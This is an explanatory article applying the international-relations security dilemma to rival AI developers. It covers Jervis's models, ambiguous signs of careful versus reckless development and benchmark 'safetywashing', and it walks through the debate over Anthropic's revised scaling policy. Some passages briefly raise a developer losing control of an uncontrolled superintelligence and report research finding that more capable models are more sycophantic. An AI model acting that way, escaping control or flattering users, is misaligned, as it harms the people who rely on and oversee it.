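# The security dilemma and misperception of intent between rival AI developers

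## What is the security dilemma, and how does it apply to AI developers?

A security dilemma arises when steps one party takes for its own safety make others less safe, or make them feel less safe, and provoke a response. The idea comes from international relations, where scholars use it to explain arms races and wars that neither side wanted. Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied it to frontier developers, the companies and state projects that build AI systems among the most capable yet.

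Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, each plan to spend six months testing their next model for dangerous behaviour before releasing it. Alder's managers learn that Birch has rented an enormous data centre. They cannot tell what it is for, so they cut their own testing to four months to avoid falling behind. Birch's managers see the earlier release date, decide that Alder never took testing seriously, and cut theirs to two. To Alder's managers, this looks like proof that they were right to worry. Yet each company would have kept to six months if it had been sure the other would too. Both are careful developers, meaning developers that slow down when safety requires it and rivals do the same, whereas a reckless developer would have hurried anyway.

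### Fear without malice

The political scientist John Herz coined the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He traced the dilemma to anarchy, which in political science means the absence of a common government, not necessarily disorder. Groups that live side by side without a higher authority must protect themselves, so they gather power. But power that protects one group could also subdue its neighbours, so the neighbours gather more, and the first group ends up no safer. Herz called this the "vicious circle of security and power accumulation". He saw the standoff between two nuclear-armed blocs as just the extreme form of a problem as old as human society.

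The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached almost the same idea at the same time, but he stressed how little people can know of one another. In a 1950 essay, he argued that war can come from misunderstanding between states that sincerely want peace, with no "special wickedness" on either side. According to QOSHE's *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026), the kind of fear Thomas Hobbes described hides their peaceful intentions until even leaders anxious to avoid a war come to think it inevitable. Booth and Wheeler's *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008) recounts that Butterfield, in a 1951 book, used the term "irreducible dilemma" for decision-makers' inability to enter into the fear they themselves inspire. Butterfield saw no chance that statesmen would overcome their mutual suspicion, while Herz thought that adversaries could learn to recognise it for what it was.

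Private citizens mostly avoid the security dilemma because they can protect themselves without threatening others. As Jervis pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), people who put bars on their windows and avoid dark streets alarm only criminals. States seldom have such harmless options. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, British leaders called it an offensive weapon aimed at them. They often overlooked that the British navy already threatened German trade and colonies.

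Booth and Wheeler split the security dilemma into two decisions. Leaders must first judge whether a rival's preparations are for protection or attack, and then choose a response, which may aim to deter or reassure. Alder's managers made the wrong judgment, and their response made the situation worse. Booth and Wheeler use the term "security dilemma" only when leaders are in real doubt about a rival's intent. Once leaders have concluded that a rival is definitely hostile, Booth and Wheeler call the situation a strategic challenge. Some of the doubt is about the future, because a rival's peaceful leaders may later be replaced by others who aren't bound by today's assurances.

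### Two models with opposite advice

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Robert Jervis, the American political scientist quoted above, set out two rival accounts of how such doubt leads to war. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a 2017 teaching handout, compares them. In both models, one side takes a step that it believes will make a rival behave better, but the rival behaves worse as a result. The models differ on which step has this effect.

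In the spiral model, the mistake that leads to conflict is a threat or punishment. The target becomes frightened or angry and hardens its position. The side that made the threat assumes it was too mild and makes a bigger one, and two parties with only minor differences end up in a confrontation. Under this model, the better policy is to conciliate. In the deterrence model, the mistake is a concession. The target concludes that pressure works and presses for more. When the conceding side finally draws a line, the target doesn't believe the warning, and it may cross the line and start a war. To prevent this, the side under pressure should stand firm from the beginning.

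The two models lead to opposite policies because aggressors and frightened rivals respond differently to the same act. A threat that would stop an aggressor confirms the worst fears of a rival that is merely scared, and a concession that would calm the scared rival encourages the aggressor. Leaders who pick the wrong model do not easily learn from experience. If threats bring more hostility, a believer in deterrence takes this as evidence of aggression and calls for more firmness. Leaders can also make the opposite mistake. British leaders of the 1930s, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War, treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis thought their policy was well designed for a Germany content with its place in Europe, but that it "helped destroy Europe" when applied to the Germany that existed.

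The MIT OpenCourseWare handout lists conditions that favour one approach or the other. Firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows itself to be one. Concessions are riskier when the rival is strong, and riskier still when the thing conceded is cumulative, so that having it makes the rival better able to take more. That last condition matters a good deal for AI. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, a lead given up this year may be a wider lead next year, and a developer then has grounds for hesitation even towards a rival it believes to be frightened and nothing worse. (Some rivals may in fact be aggressive, in which case the deterrence model has the stronger claim.)

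A set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes from 2018 reserves the term "spiral model" for conflicts fed by misperception and distinguishes them from "tragic spirals," which come from security competition. In a tragic spiral, the parties may understand each other's intentions correctly, but each arms because the other's weapons are dangerous whatever their present owner intends. Charles Glaser's 1997 article *The Security Dilemma Revisited* makes the related argument that the security dilemma gives the spiral a rational foundation, so the spiral does not depend on anyone being foolish. In the invented case, a truthful account of Birch's plans would have corrected Alder's misperception, but it would have done less to ease the worry that Birch might change hands or build something it could not control.

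### Jervis's four cases

In a 1978 article, Jervis asked why fear and anarchy do not keep every pair of neighbouring states permanently on the brink of war, and he used two variables to explain much of the answer.

One factor is the offence-defence balance, which is whether attacking or defending has the advantage at equal effort. It determines whether an arms race levels off. Suppose each side can offset a dollar of its rival's added forces with 50 cents of its own. If one side spends $100 million, the other restores its safety with $50 million, the first responds with $25 million, and total spending approaches $200 million. If offsetting a dollar instead takes $1.50, the successive additions are $100 million, $150 million, $225 million and $338 million, and spending never levels off. In general, if each side responds to an increase of *x* with an increase of *kx*, the total settles at *x*/(1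 − *k*) when *k* is below one and grows without limit otherwise. The numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning about shrinking responses is Jervis's. The balance also affects crises, because when a given force achieves more by striking than by waiting, tension alone becomes a reason to strike.

The other variable is distinguishability, or how well an observer can tell defensive from offensive preparations. Fortifications are the standard example of a recognisable defence, because they cannot be moved forward to attack. Most weapons are harder to classify. A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reprints in part, shows how the same preparation can be called defensive or offensive depending on who makes it. If Britain built a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, and Russia did not, the writer counted that as a defensive advantage for Britain. If Russia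 built one and Britain did not, the advantage was offensive. If both built, Britain would have spent its money for nothing but would be no worse off. The writer therefore concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would.

Put together, the variables give four cases. The table follows Jervis's own labels and examples.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
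|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive preparations look alike** | "Doubly dangerous". Parties that want only safety arm and act as aggressors do. Nearest match: Europe before 1914. | A security dilemma exists, but the parties' needs may be compatible. Nearest match: most periods of history. |
| **Offensive and defensive preparations look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; its preparation gives warning. Hypothetical match: nuclear forces based on submarines, with very effective ways of hunting them. | "Doubly stable". Europe in the first decade of the twentieth century, had its leaders understood their own technology. |

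The top left case is the worst because it removes both of the things that limit fear in the other cases. When defence is strong, a party can wait to see what a rival does and still survive. When preparations are recognisable, it can identify an aggressor, because an aggressor must build the tools of attack. Without either, a party that wants only to be left alone cannot protect itself without threatening others, cannot prove its good intentions by what it acquires, and cannot safely wait for better evidence about anyone else. Jervis conceded that no historical situation fits this case completely. Even before 1914 the powers got through several crises without a general war, which his theory does not easily explain.

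In 1914, beliefs about war mattered more than the facts. Most decision-makers expected a short, decisive war like Bismarck's, but trenches and machine guns had given the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis wrote that if the armies had known this, they would have run for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. The same lesson applies to any technology that no one has yet used in earnest.

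Some scholars reject the scheme or parts of it. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the dilemma and almost always compete, and that the structure of the international system explains this better than offence-defence theory does. If he is right, a shift towards defence would calm AI rivals much less than Jervis's table suggests. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, identifies a problem with the supposedly safest case. When defence has the advantage, every state buys defences, so buying them reveals nothing about motive. On his account, states can show their motives without endangering themselves only where offence and defence differ and neither has the advantage. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* challenges the assumption that more offensive advantage is always worse. In its model, two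 states choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and welfare follows a U-shape as offensive advantage grows, with the best outcome under strong defence and the worst somewhere in the middle. None of these objections makes the top left case safe, but they cast doubt on using the table to rank every policy by how safe it is.

### What the terms mean for AI

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some writers think it would give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for the holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this could happen: AI systems speed up AI research, the improved systems speed it up further, and one country pulls away before others can react. The paper treats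 this outcome as uncertain but argues that the mere possibility could set off an intense security dilemma, since rivals have to act before anyone knows whether it will happen.

The rivals are either companies within one country, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, or states, above all the United States and China.

Between AI developers, two events take the place of an attack by a rival state. A rival may gain a decisive strategic advantage and end everyone else's independence, perhaps without violence. Or a rival may release a system that nobody controls, or lose control of one it has built. The second event has no real counterpart in Herz's and Jervis's work, because a conquering army does not normally destroy the country that sent it, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten its makers along with everyone else. A developer could also cause it without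 ill will. Alder's managers may believe that Birch's are decent people and still fear them, because decent people can be careless. A developer therefore has to judge a rival's competence as well as its intent.

Defence is harder to translate to AI development. Some defensive measures look familiar, such as guarding a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) against theft, securing computer networks and researching how to keep AI systems under control. But the obvious protection against a rival's decisive lead is to keep pace or get ahead, which is what the rival fears. A developer's own caution does not protect it from a rival's accident. Rendall and colleagues warn that when developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious of them may decide for everyone. A careful developer can only try to get there first, stop the others or persuade them, and the first two threaten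 its rivals.

This is why much of the writing on advanced AI places it in the top left corner of Jervis's table, where offence has the advantage and is hard to distinguish from defence. On offence, Rendall and colleagues collect warnings that AI could help attackers invent biological weapons, or locate the submarines and mobile missile launchers on which nuclear deterrence rests. On distinguishability, Meserole argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (2018) that AI is not a single weapon. Militaries build it into tanks, submarines, supply systems and command centres, and strategists cannot know how a rival will use it or how powerful it will become. Inspectors can count missiles, but a model that finds vulnerabilities in a computer network is equally useful for patching and exploiting them. To outsiders, a frontier AI project motivated by safety may look like any other.

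The first half of that case is weaker than the second. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, and other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead before its holder can exploit it. Nobody has observed a conflict between superintelligent systems, so the claim that offence has the advantage rests on argument alone. But Rendall and colleagues reply that even a mistaken fear of a first strike can make states quick to attack in a crisis, and 1914 is the obvious precedent.

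The dilemma also depends on how much each party stands to lose. Jervis thought the fear of exploitation was the strongest force behind it, and he compared Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was protected by the sea and could wait for a troublemaker to show his intentions before acting. Austria had strong powers on every side and would have been in grave danger by then, so its leaders reacted early and meddled in their neighbours' affairs. If a rival might gain a decisive strategic advantage, every developer and every state would be in Austria's position, unable to wait safely for the rival's intentions to become clear.

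A party in that position may consider a preemptive or a preventive attack. A preemptive attack is a strike by a party that believes its rival is about to strike or complete a decisive step. An example is sabotaging a training run that seems days away from producing a superintelligence. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later, even if the rival threatens nobody now. An example is bombing data centres because their owner looks set to be ahead in five years. The preemptive attacker needs to know what the rival is about to do, while the preventive attacker needs only a forecast of the rival's strength, so proof of the rival's present good intentions may not remove the motive. Bismarck, whom Jervis quotes, called preventive war suicide "from fear of death". He also said that no government that thought war inevitable would be foolish enough to let the enemy pick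 the moment.

### Companies are not states

Herz began with actors that have no common government, but companies in the same country do have one. Alder would face prosecution if it hacked or burned down Birch's data centre. Courts will enforce a contract between the two. A regulator could also order both to test for six months, which would end their race without either having to trust the other. States have no comparable authority above them, and Rendall and colleagues note that regulation can sometimes halt a race to the bottom but is hard to achieve outside a sovereign state.

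Losing also has different consequences for companies and states. When a company fails, its staff find other employers. A state that loses to a rival with a decisive strategic advantage loses its sovereignty, and its citizens have no comparable way out. Companies also sell their products, so a competitor can buy access to a released model and measure its capabilities, though it can't do this with unreleased models. Meserole counted markets among the important sources of information about AI capabilities, and warned that a complete technological separation between the United States and China would shut that source off.

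Competition law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back output, so a private pact between Alder and Birch to delay their models might be illegal even if safety were the only motive. Governments are free to sign such a pact with one another, but no court stands above them to enforce it.

The analogy therefore holds better between states than between companies, but the two levels are hard to separate. Rendall and colleagues observe that opponents of AI regulation in the United States, including the Trump administration, cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. Washington could slow a race between American companies with a single rule, but may let it continue because of a rivalry with other states that it cannot regulate. A common government also protects Alder from Birch only as long as it is stronger than Birch, and a company with a decisive strategic advantage would, by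 definition, no longer have to obey it.

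## Why does careful AI development look like reckless racing from outside?

Alder's managers saw Birch's data centre and could not tell what it was for. Most of what a rival can see of a frontier developer is just as ambiguous, because careful and reckless developers need the same chips, engineers and investors. A visible sign helps a rival tell them apart only if one type of developer is more likely to produce it than the other, and few signs meet that condition.

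| What a rival sees | Why a careful developer would do it | Why a reckless developer would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Large computing capacity | To study and test models as capable as its rivals' | To train the next model sooner |
| Hiring of leading researchers | Safety research needs people who understand frontier models | Capability research needs the same people |
| Heavy fundraising | To afford long tests without going bankrupt | To outspend competitors |
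| Frequent releases | It has finished its tests and needs the revenue | It has skipped its tests |
| Long gaps between releases | Its tests take time | It is keeping its best models to speed up its own research |
| Secrecy | To keep models and methods from thieves and reckless rivals | To hide the race, or the lack of tests |

Some of these signs would be more useful if outsiders could see more detail. An analyst can estimate a data centre's electricity use from a satellite photograph, but not how its owner divides the chips between training new models and testing existing ones. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says a careful developer wants the hardware because safety work depends largely on "access to frontier technology", so a failed training run or a shortage of chips would hurt that work too. Outsiders can't infer a developer's motives from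 either the chips or the essay, because a company that cared only about winning would buy the same chips and could publish the same essay.

Raising money can also make it harder for a developer to stay careful, because investors expect returns. A rival could therefore trust a developer's present managers completely and still worry about a record share sale.

Secrecy is the hardest sign to interpret. A careful developer has to guard its models' weights, because a thief who had them could run the models without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's published safety roadmap lists preventing the theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models among its goals. A careful developer also has reason to hide its training methods, especially from rivals it considers reckless, and to withhold details of its safeguards that would help an attacker bypass them. But a developer that ran no tests would keep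 the same things secret and give the same reasons. The legitimate reasons for secrecy also grow stronger as models become more dangerous, so rivals may have the least information about each other when they need it most.

Outsiders can learn a little about how careful a developer is from what it keeps secret. Weights and training recipes are worth stealing, so keeping them secret reveals almost nothing. A developer has less excuse for hiding whether it ran the tests it promised, how long they took, or whether a manager overruled the results, since a thief could do little with that information.

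### Where safety work and capability work overlap

Even a rival that could watch the research would often be unsure whether it was meant to make AI safer or more capable, because some of the main safety methods do both.

The oldest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern version in 2017, partly as a way of giving AI systems goals that are too complicated to write down. The method also turned out to be very valuable commercially. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI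 used the method again for ChatGPT, whose success drew a great deal of new money and competition into the field. An outsider who heard in 2021 that OpenAI was expanding this research could have correctly called it either safety work or product development.

Computer security has a similar overlap. To find a flaw in a program, a model reads the code, guesses which unexpected input might break it, and tests the guess, often by writing a working attack. Attackers need all of these steps, and so do defenders, who have to know that a flaw is real before they spend time repairing it. The two differ in whom they tell and how soon a repair follows, and a rival can't learn either from the model. A developer might try to help defenders by giving them the model first and withholding it from everyone else, but to a foreign government without access, that would look much like a country and its allies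 keeping a weapon to themselves.

The newest overlap between safety and capability research is in work done by AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a campaign group's attack on the company, quotes Anthropic as saying that it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". AI agents could also do safety research, for example by looking for training methods that make a model more honest. But an agent that can devise and test methods for raising an honesty score can do the same for a programming score. The approach may suit capability research better, because programming tests have right answers and many safety questions do not. A rival that learned of thousands of such agents running in Birch's data centre would not know which kind of score they were raising, and Birch could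 switch them to the other kind overnight.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A developer could try to prove its care by publishing its results on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of properties such as honesty or resistance to misuse. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether such tests measure anything separate from general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on its results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score was the model's position on the first principal component, the single dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the models' results on each safety benchmark, with the safety results arranged so that higher always meant safer.

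For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything under 40% as low. These are some of their results:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
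| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A reckless developer that only trained larger models would therefore have rising safety scores to publish, and the paper's title refers to presenting such gains as safety progress. The bottom row is less surprising than it may seem, because a model that knows more biology will know more dangerous biology. The sycophancy result is more worrying, because nothing in the definition of sycophancy requires more capable models to be more sycophantic.

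Truthfulness matters even if it correlates highly with capability and improves with scale alone, but a rival can't then take it as evidence of special effort. The correlation also depends on the measure used. Ren and colleagues measured in two ways how well language models judge their own uncertainty. Results on the Brier score, a common measure, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while results on the other measure had a correlation of only 20.1%. A developer could report whichever measure made it look better.

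*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and found that benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Scores on one version of a well-known bias test correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. That version is often the only bias measure developers report when they release a new commercial model.

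*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines tests for agents, which are models that take actions on a user's behalf. In one test, a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.690, ahead of five of the 21 models tested. Among 18 models that took three of the tests, the small Llama-3.1-8B did best at not completing harmful tasks and worst at recognising harmless records as harmless. The tests measure different behaviour, so Wang and colleagues do not think the disagreement makes any of them invalid, but it does mean that a single score cannot represent a model's safety.

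There is some evidence that a developer's safety work shows up in test results. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, found that training aimed specifically at safety had reduced vulnerability by more than scaling alone would predict. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) collected preliminary reports that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. If a highly capable model does well on a test where capability lowers the score, its developer has probably worked on safety. A rival would learn more about that work from a few such results than from many high scores on other tests.

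### Why inspectors might not settle the matter

In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published a theory of why states manage to limit some dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, but not others. The theory has two variables: distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and integration, or how widely a technology is used within the armed forces and the civilian economy. Careful versus reckless development is a different distinction, but the reasoning about distinguishability also applies to it.

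When military and civilian uses of a technology look alike, inspectors have to see more before they can rule out cheating. When the technology is in wide use, inspections also expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. States can usually cope with either problem alone. Warships were in wide use but easy to recognise by their guns and armour, so the naval powers limited them in the Washington Treaty of 1922, relying on their own intelligence instead of inspections. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but an inspector inside it learns little about the rest of a country's forces, and states accepted intrusive inspections. West German officials even saw an advantage in them, because Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could check that Bonn was not building a bomb.

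Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control. Anti-satellite weapons fell into it. A spacecraft that clears debris can also destroy satellites, so a ban would have needed close inspection, and American officials feared what else Soviet inspectors would learn. The talks failed, but the two governments agreed to detailed missile inspections in the same period, which suggests that hostility alone does not explain the failure.

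It is hard for outsiders to verify whether an AI system is meant for civilian or military use. The same systems can manage supply chains and coordinate drones, and an inspector who saw enough to tell the uses apart could also learn a company's algorithms and a military's weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe made this argument briefly in 2023 and at more length in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

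Careful and reckless development may be even harder to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe judge how distinguishable civilian and military systems are partly by their physical differences and partly by how fast an owner can convert a civilian system to military use. Refitting a merchant ship as a warship takes months in a visible dockyard, but a developer can go from careful to reckless in an afternoon by cancelling a test, without changing any hardware.

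The theory leaves some room for hope. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* places the computing clusters used for frontier training between the nuclear and biological cases, because inspectors can find thousands of advanced chips in one place. Knowing that a cluster exists does not reveal what its owner is doing with it, but it limits how large a project anyone can hide. Vaynman and Volpe also think governments could create differences that don't arise naturally, for example by requiring military systems to run on distinct hardware. As an alternative, they proposed in 2023 regulating what states do with AI rather than what they possess. They admitted that this allows a response only after the damage, which is a serious weakness if the damage is an uncontrolled superintelligence.

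### One company, two readings

Well-informed people have reached opposite conclusions about Anthropic. The company has argued since its early years that AI could be catastrophic and that it should build AI anyway. Its *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in 2023, called safety research urgently important and gave the company's motto as "show, don't tell". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains the strategy in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that several organisations will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does, and that the danger depends on how they build it. In his view, a company that develops and publishes good safeguards gives competitors something to copy and a reason to copy it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them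 choose Anthropic, and that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in the practice.

Anthropic also had a policy that seemed to bind it. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this unilateral commitment. The new version relies instead on published risk reports, external review, a safety roadmap and recommendations for the whole industry (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

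Anthropic's reason for narrowing its safety pledge closely follows the logic of the security dilemma. The company wrote that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, adds that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

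Anthropic's decision not to slow down alone is consistent with careful development, because its rivals had not promised to pause. But a reckless developer could make the same decision, since any company in a race can point to a rival that has not stopped. Critics could also say that a promise to stop has value only if the company keeps it when stopping would hurt its business.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its safety reputation to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it, and concludes that "Anthropic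 is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the centre's newsletter, that more than a thousand people had signed by 24 November.

Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, noted that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They include safety researchers, open-source advocates and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. A few, such as xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, have built rival AI companies, but commercial interest can't explain a list that also includes three Fields medallists and the leaders of PauseAI. But signatories who want AI stopped are unlikely to agree with those who want it accelerated on what Anthropic should have done instead.

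The fullest case against Anthropic comes from the Future of Life Institute, whose two leaders signed the statement. The institute notes that Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that Claude writes over 90% of its own code, and that in a leaked 2023 presentation the company promised investors an algorithm for "AI self-teaching". The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accuses the company of wearing "two faces", one for the public and one for investors. The prospectus is another ambiguous sign, though, because securities law requires a company selling shares to disclose important facts about its business, so the disclosure doesn't show whether Anthropic is proud of the figure or afraid of it.

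In his November essay, which is not a reply to the statement, Amodei concedes part of the charge. He writes that the Race to the Top works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and he says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then develop advanced AI first, but he does want AI companies to slow down. Whether the strategy makes the world safer depends on how much Anthropic's example has made rivals more careful and how much its lead has sped them up. Amodei estimates neither effect, and outsiders can't easily do so.

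When Amodei published the first part of the essay in September, Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nobody could read it neutrally. People who trust Amodei would see responsible leadership, and people who think he is a huckster would see more salesmanship. Karpf himself thinks that Amodei means what he says but that his commercial ambitions outweigh his worries, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". On this third reading, the company is sincere and still dangerous. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, seems to hold a version of it, because he warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". If they are right, proof of Amodei's sincerity would not reassure a rival much.

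Better evidence would come from situations in which a careful company and a reckless one would behave differently. The clearest would be a binding limit on every developer, which would remove Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pledge. A careful company would accept the limit even if it lost its lead as a result. In his essay, Amodei calls for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The Future of Life Institute replies that Anthropic would not back a California safety bill until legislators had removed key provisions, and that a leaked draft of Anthropic's own bill would weaken state efforts. The text of a federal bill, and the changes Anthropic's lobbyists request, should therefore be better evidence than another essay.

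Past sacrifices would count too, if outsiders could check them. For each release that Anthropic says it delayed, they would need to know what the tests had found, how much money the delay cost, and whether the product had been ready to release. Historians of the industry could also test the Race to the Top's prediction that rivals adopted particular safeguards soon after Anthropic did, and sooner than pressure from customers or regulators alone would have led them to.

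The most direct evidence of whether Anthropic is careful or reckless is in its internal records. It would be hard to call the company reckless if they showed that safety teams had stopped training runs even when this hurt the company, and hard to call it careful if they showed safety staff losing every argument over stopping one. Outsiders can't see these records unless Anthropic gives them access, as it has begun to do with embedded evaluators and the research group METR.

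## How does a developer come to misread a rival's intentions?

Outsiders who can't see a developer's internal records have to judge it by signs such as data centres and release dates. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how much each sign should change their minds. It starts with the prior, the probability they gave a claim before seeing the evidence. It then compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The result is the posterior, the updated probability of the claim.

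Suppose Alder's managers think there is a 20% chance that Birch is reckless. They then learn that Birch has secretly carried out a large training run. A reckless developer would do this with a probability of 0.9. A careful one would do it with a probability of 0.8, since it also needs capable models and has good reasons to guard them. The posterior is

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 22%.

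Of 100 developers like Birch, 20 would be reckless and 80 careful. Of these, 18 reckless developers and 64 careful ones would train in secret, so the chance that a developer caught training in secret is reckless would be 18 in 82, or about 22%. News that Birch trains in secret may cause a panic at Alder, but it justifies raising Alder's estimate that Birch is reckless by only about two percentage points, from 20% to 22%.

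Now suppose Alder's managers wrongly put the probability that a careful developer trains in secret at only 0.3. They expect 24 careful companies among the secret trainers instead of 64, so their posterior rises to 18 in 42, or about 43%. Their arithmetic and their information about Birch are correct, so the error comes entirely from their belief about how careful companies behave. If Alder keeps its own large training runs secret, its managers could have caught the mistake by considering their own company's behavior.

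How afraid a developer must be before racing makes sense is a separate calculation, but at 43% the managers may decide to cut Alder's testing from six months to four. Birch's managers, who also started at 20%, see the cut but don't know that Alder is afraid of them, so they too assume that a careful company would rarely do this. They reach 43% and cut Birch's testing to two months. Alder's managers take this as a second sign of recklessness, respond again, and soon see a third sign.

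| Signs Alder has seen | Chance that Birch is reckless, if careful developers show each sign with probability 0.8 | The same, if Alder wrongly assumes 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One | 22% | 43% |
| Two | 24% | 69% |
| Three | 26% | 87% |

The last column also mistakenly counts every sign as fresh evidence about Birch's character. Birch shortened its tests in response to Alder, so Alder's managers are mistaking an effect of their own behaviour for evidence of Birch's character. A careful developer that has just watched its rival cut corners is much more likely to do the same, perhaps almost as likely as a reckless one. In that case, the second sign should barely change Alder's estimate.

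### Jervis's perceptual errors

Jervis's 1976 book explains why intelligent leaders make mistakes like these. One reason is that people fit new evidence to what they already believe. If Alder's managers think Birch is reckless, they call a long safety report from Birch marketing, and they call the absence of a report concealment. Under Bayes' rule, they can't count both against Birch, because if publishing a report is evidence that Birch is reckless, not publishing one must be evidence that it isn't.

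Jervis did not think this habit was always irrational. Someone with good grounds for a belief should be slow to abandon it over one odd report, and scientists work the same way. The error is to count evidence as confirmation when it fits the opposite belief equally well. This error makes Alder's managers more confident with every item they read, although none has tested their view.

A board or a national security council may not correct one person's bias. Joshua Kertzer and three colleagues tested this in *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), a large experiment on how people judge an adversary's resolve. Groups began with higher estimates than individuals did and revised them less when new information arrived. First impressions may therefore matter more in a committee than any later signal. Career concerns can add to the problem. For *Under Pressure* (2024), Cerny and Truex surveyed nearly 500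 American foreign policy professionals about China and interviewed more than 50. They found a diversity of opinion, but many participants perceived "groupthink" or "hawkflation" in the field. An official who privately doubts that a rival is hostile may keep quiet, and colleagues may take the silence for agreement.

Jervis also found that leaders see a rival as more centralised and deliberate than it is. They see plans where there was only accident, confusion or a subordinate acting alone. Suppose that in one week Birch releases a model on a date set months earlier, its lobbyists oppose a safety bill because they are working from an old brief, and its head of testing leaves to live nearer her parents. Alder's managers conclude that Birch is preparing to race, although they would recognise such confusion at once in their own company. Governments can make the same mistake on a larger scale,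 for example if officials in Beijing read a boast by one American executive as Washington's policy.

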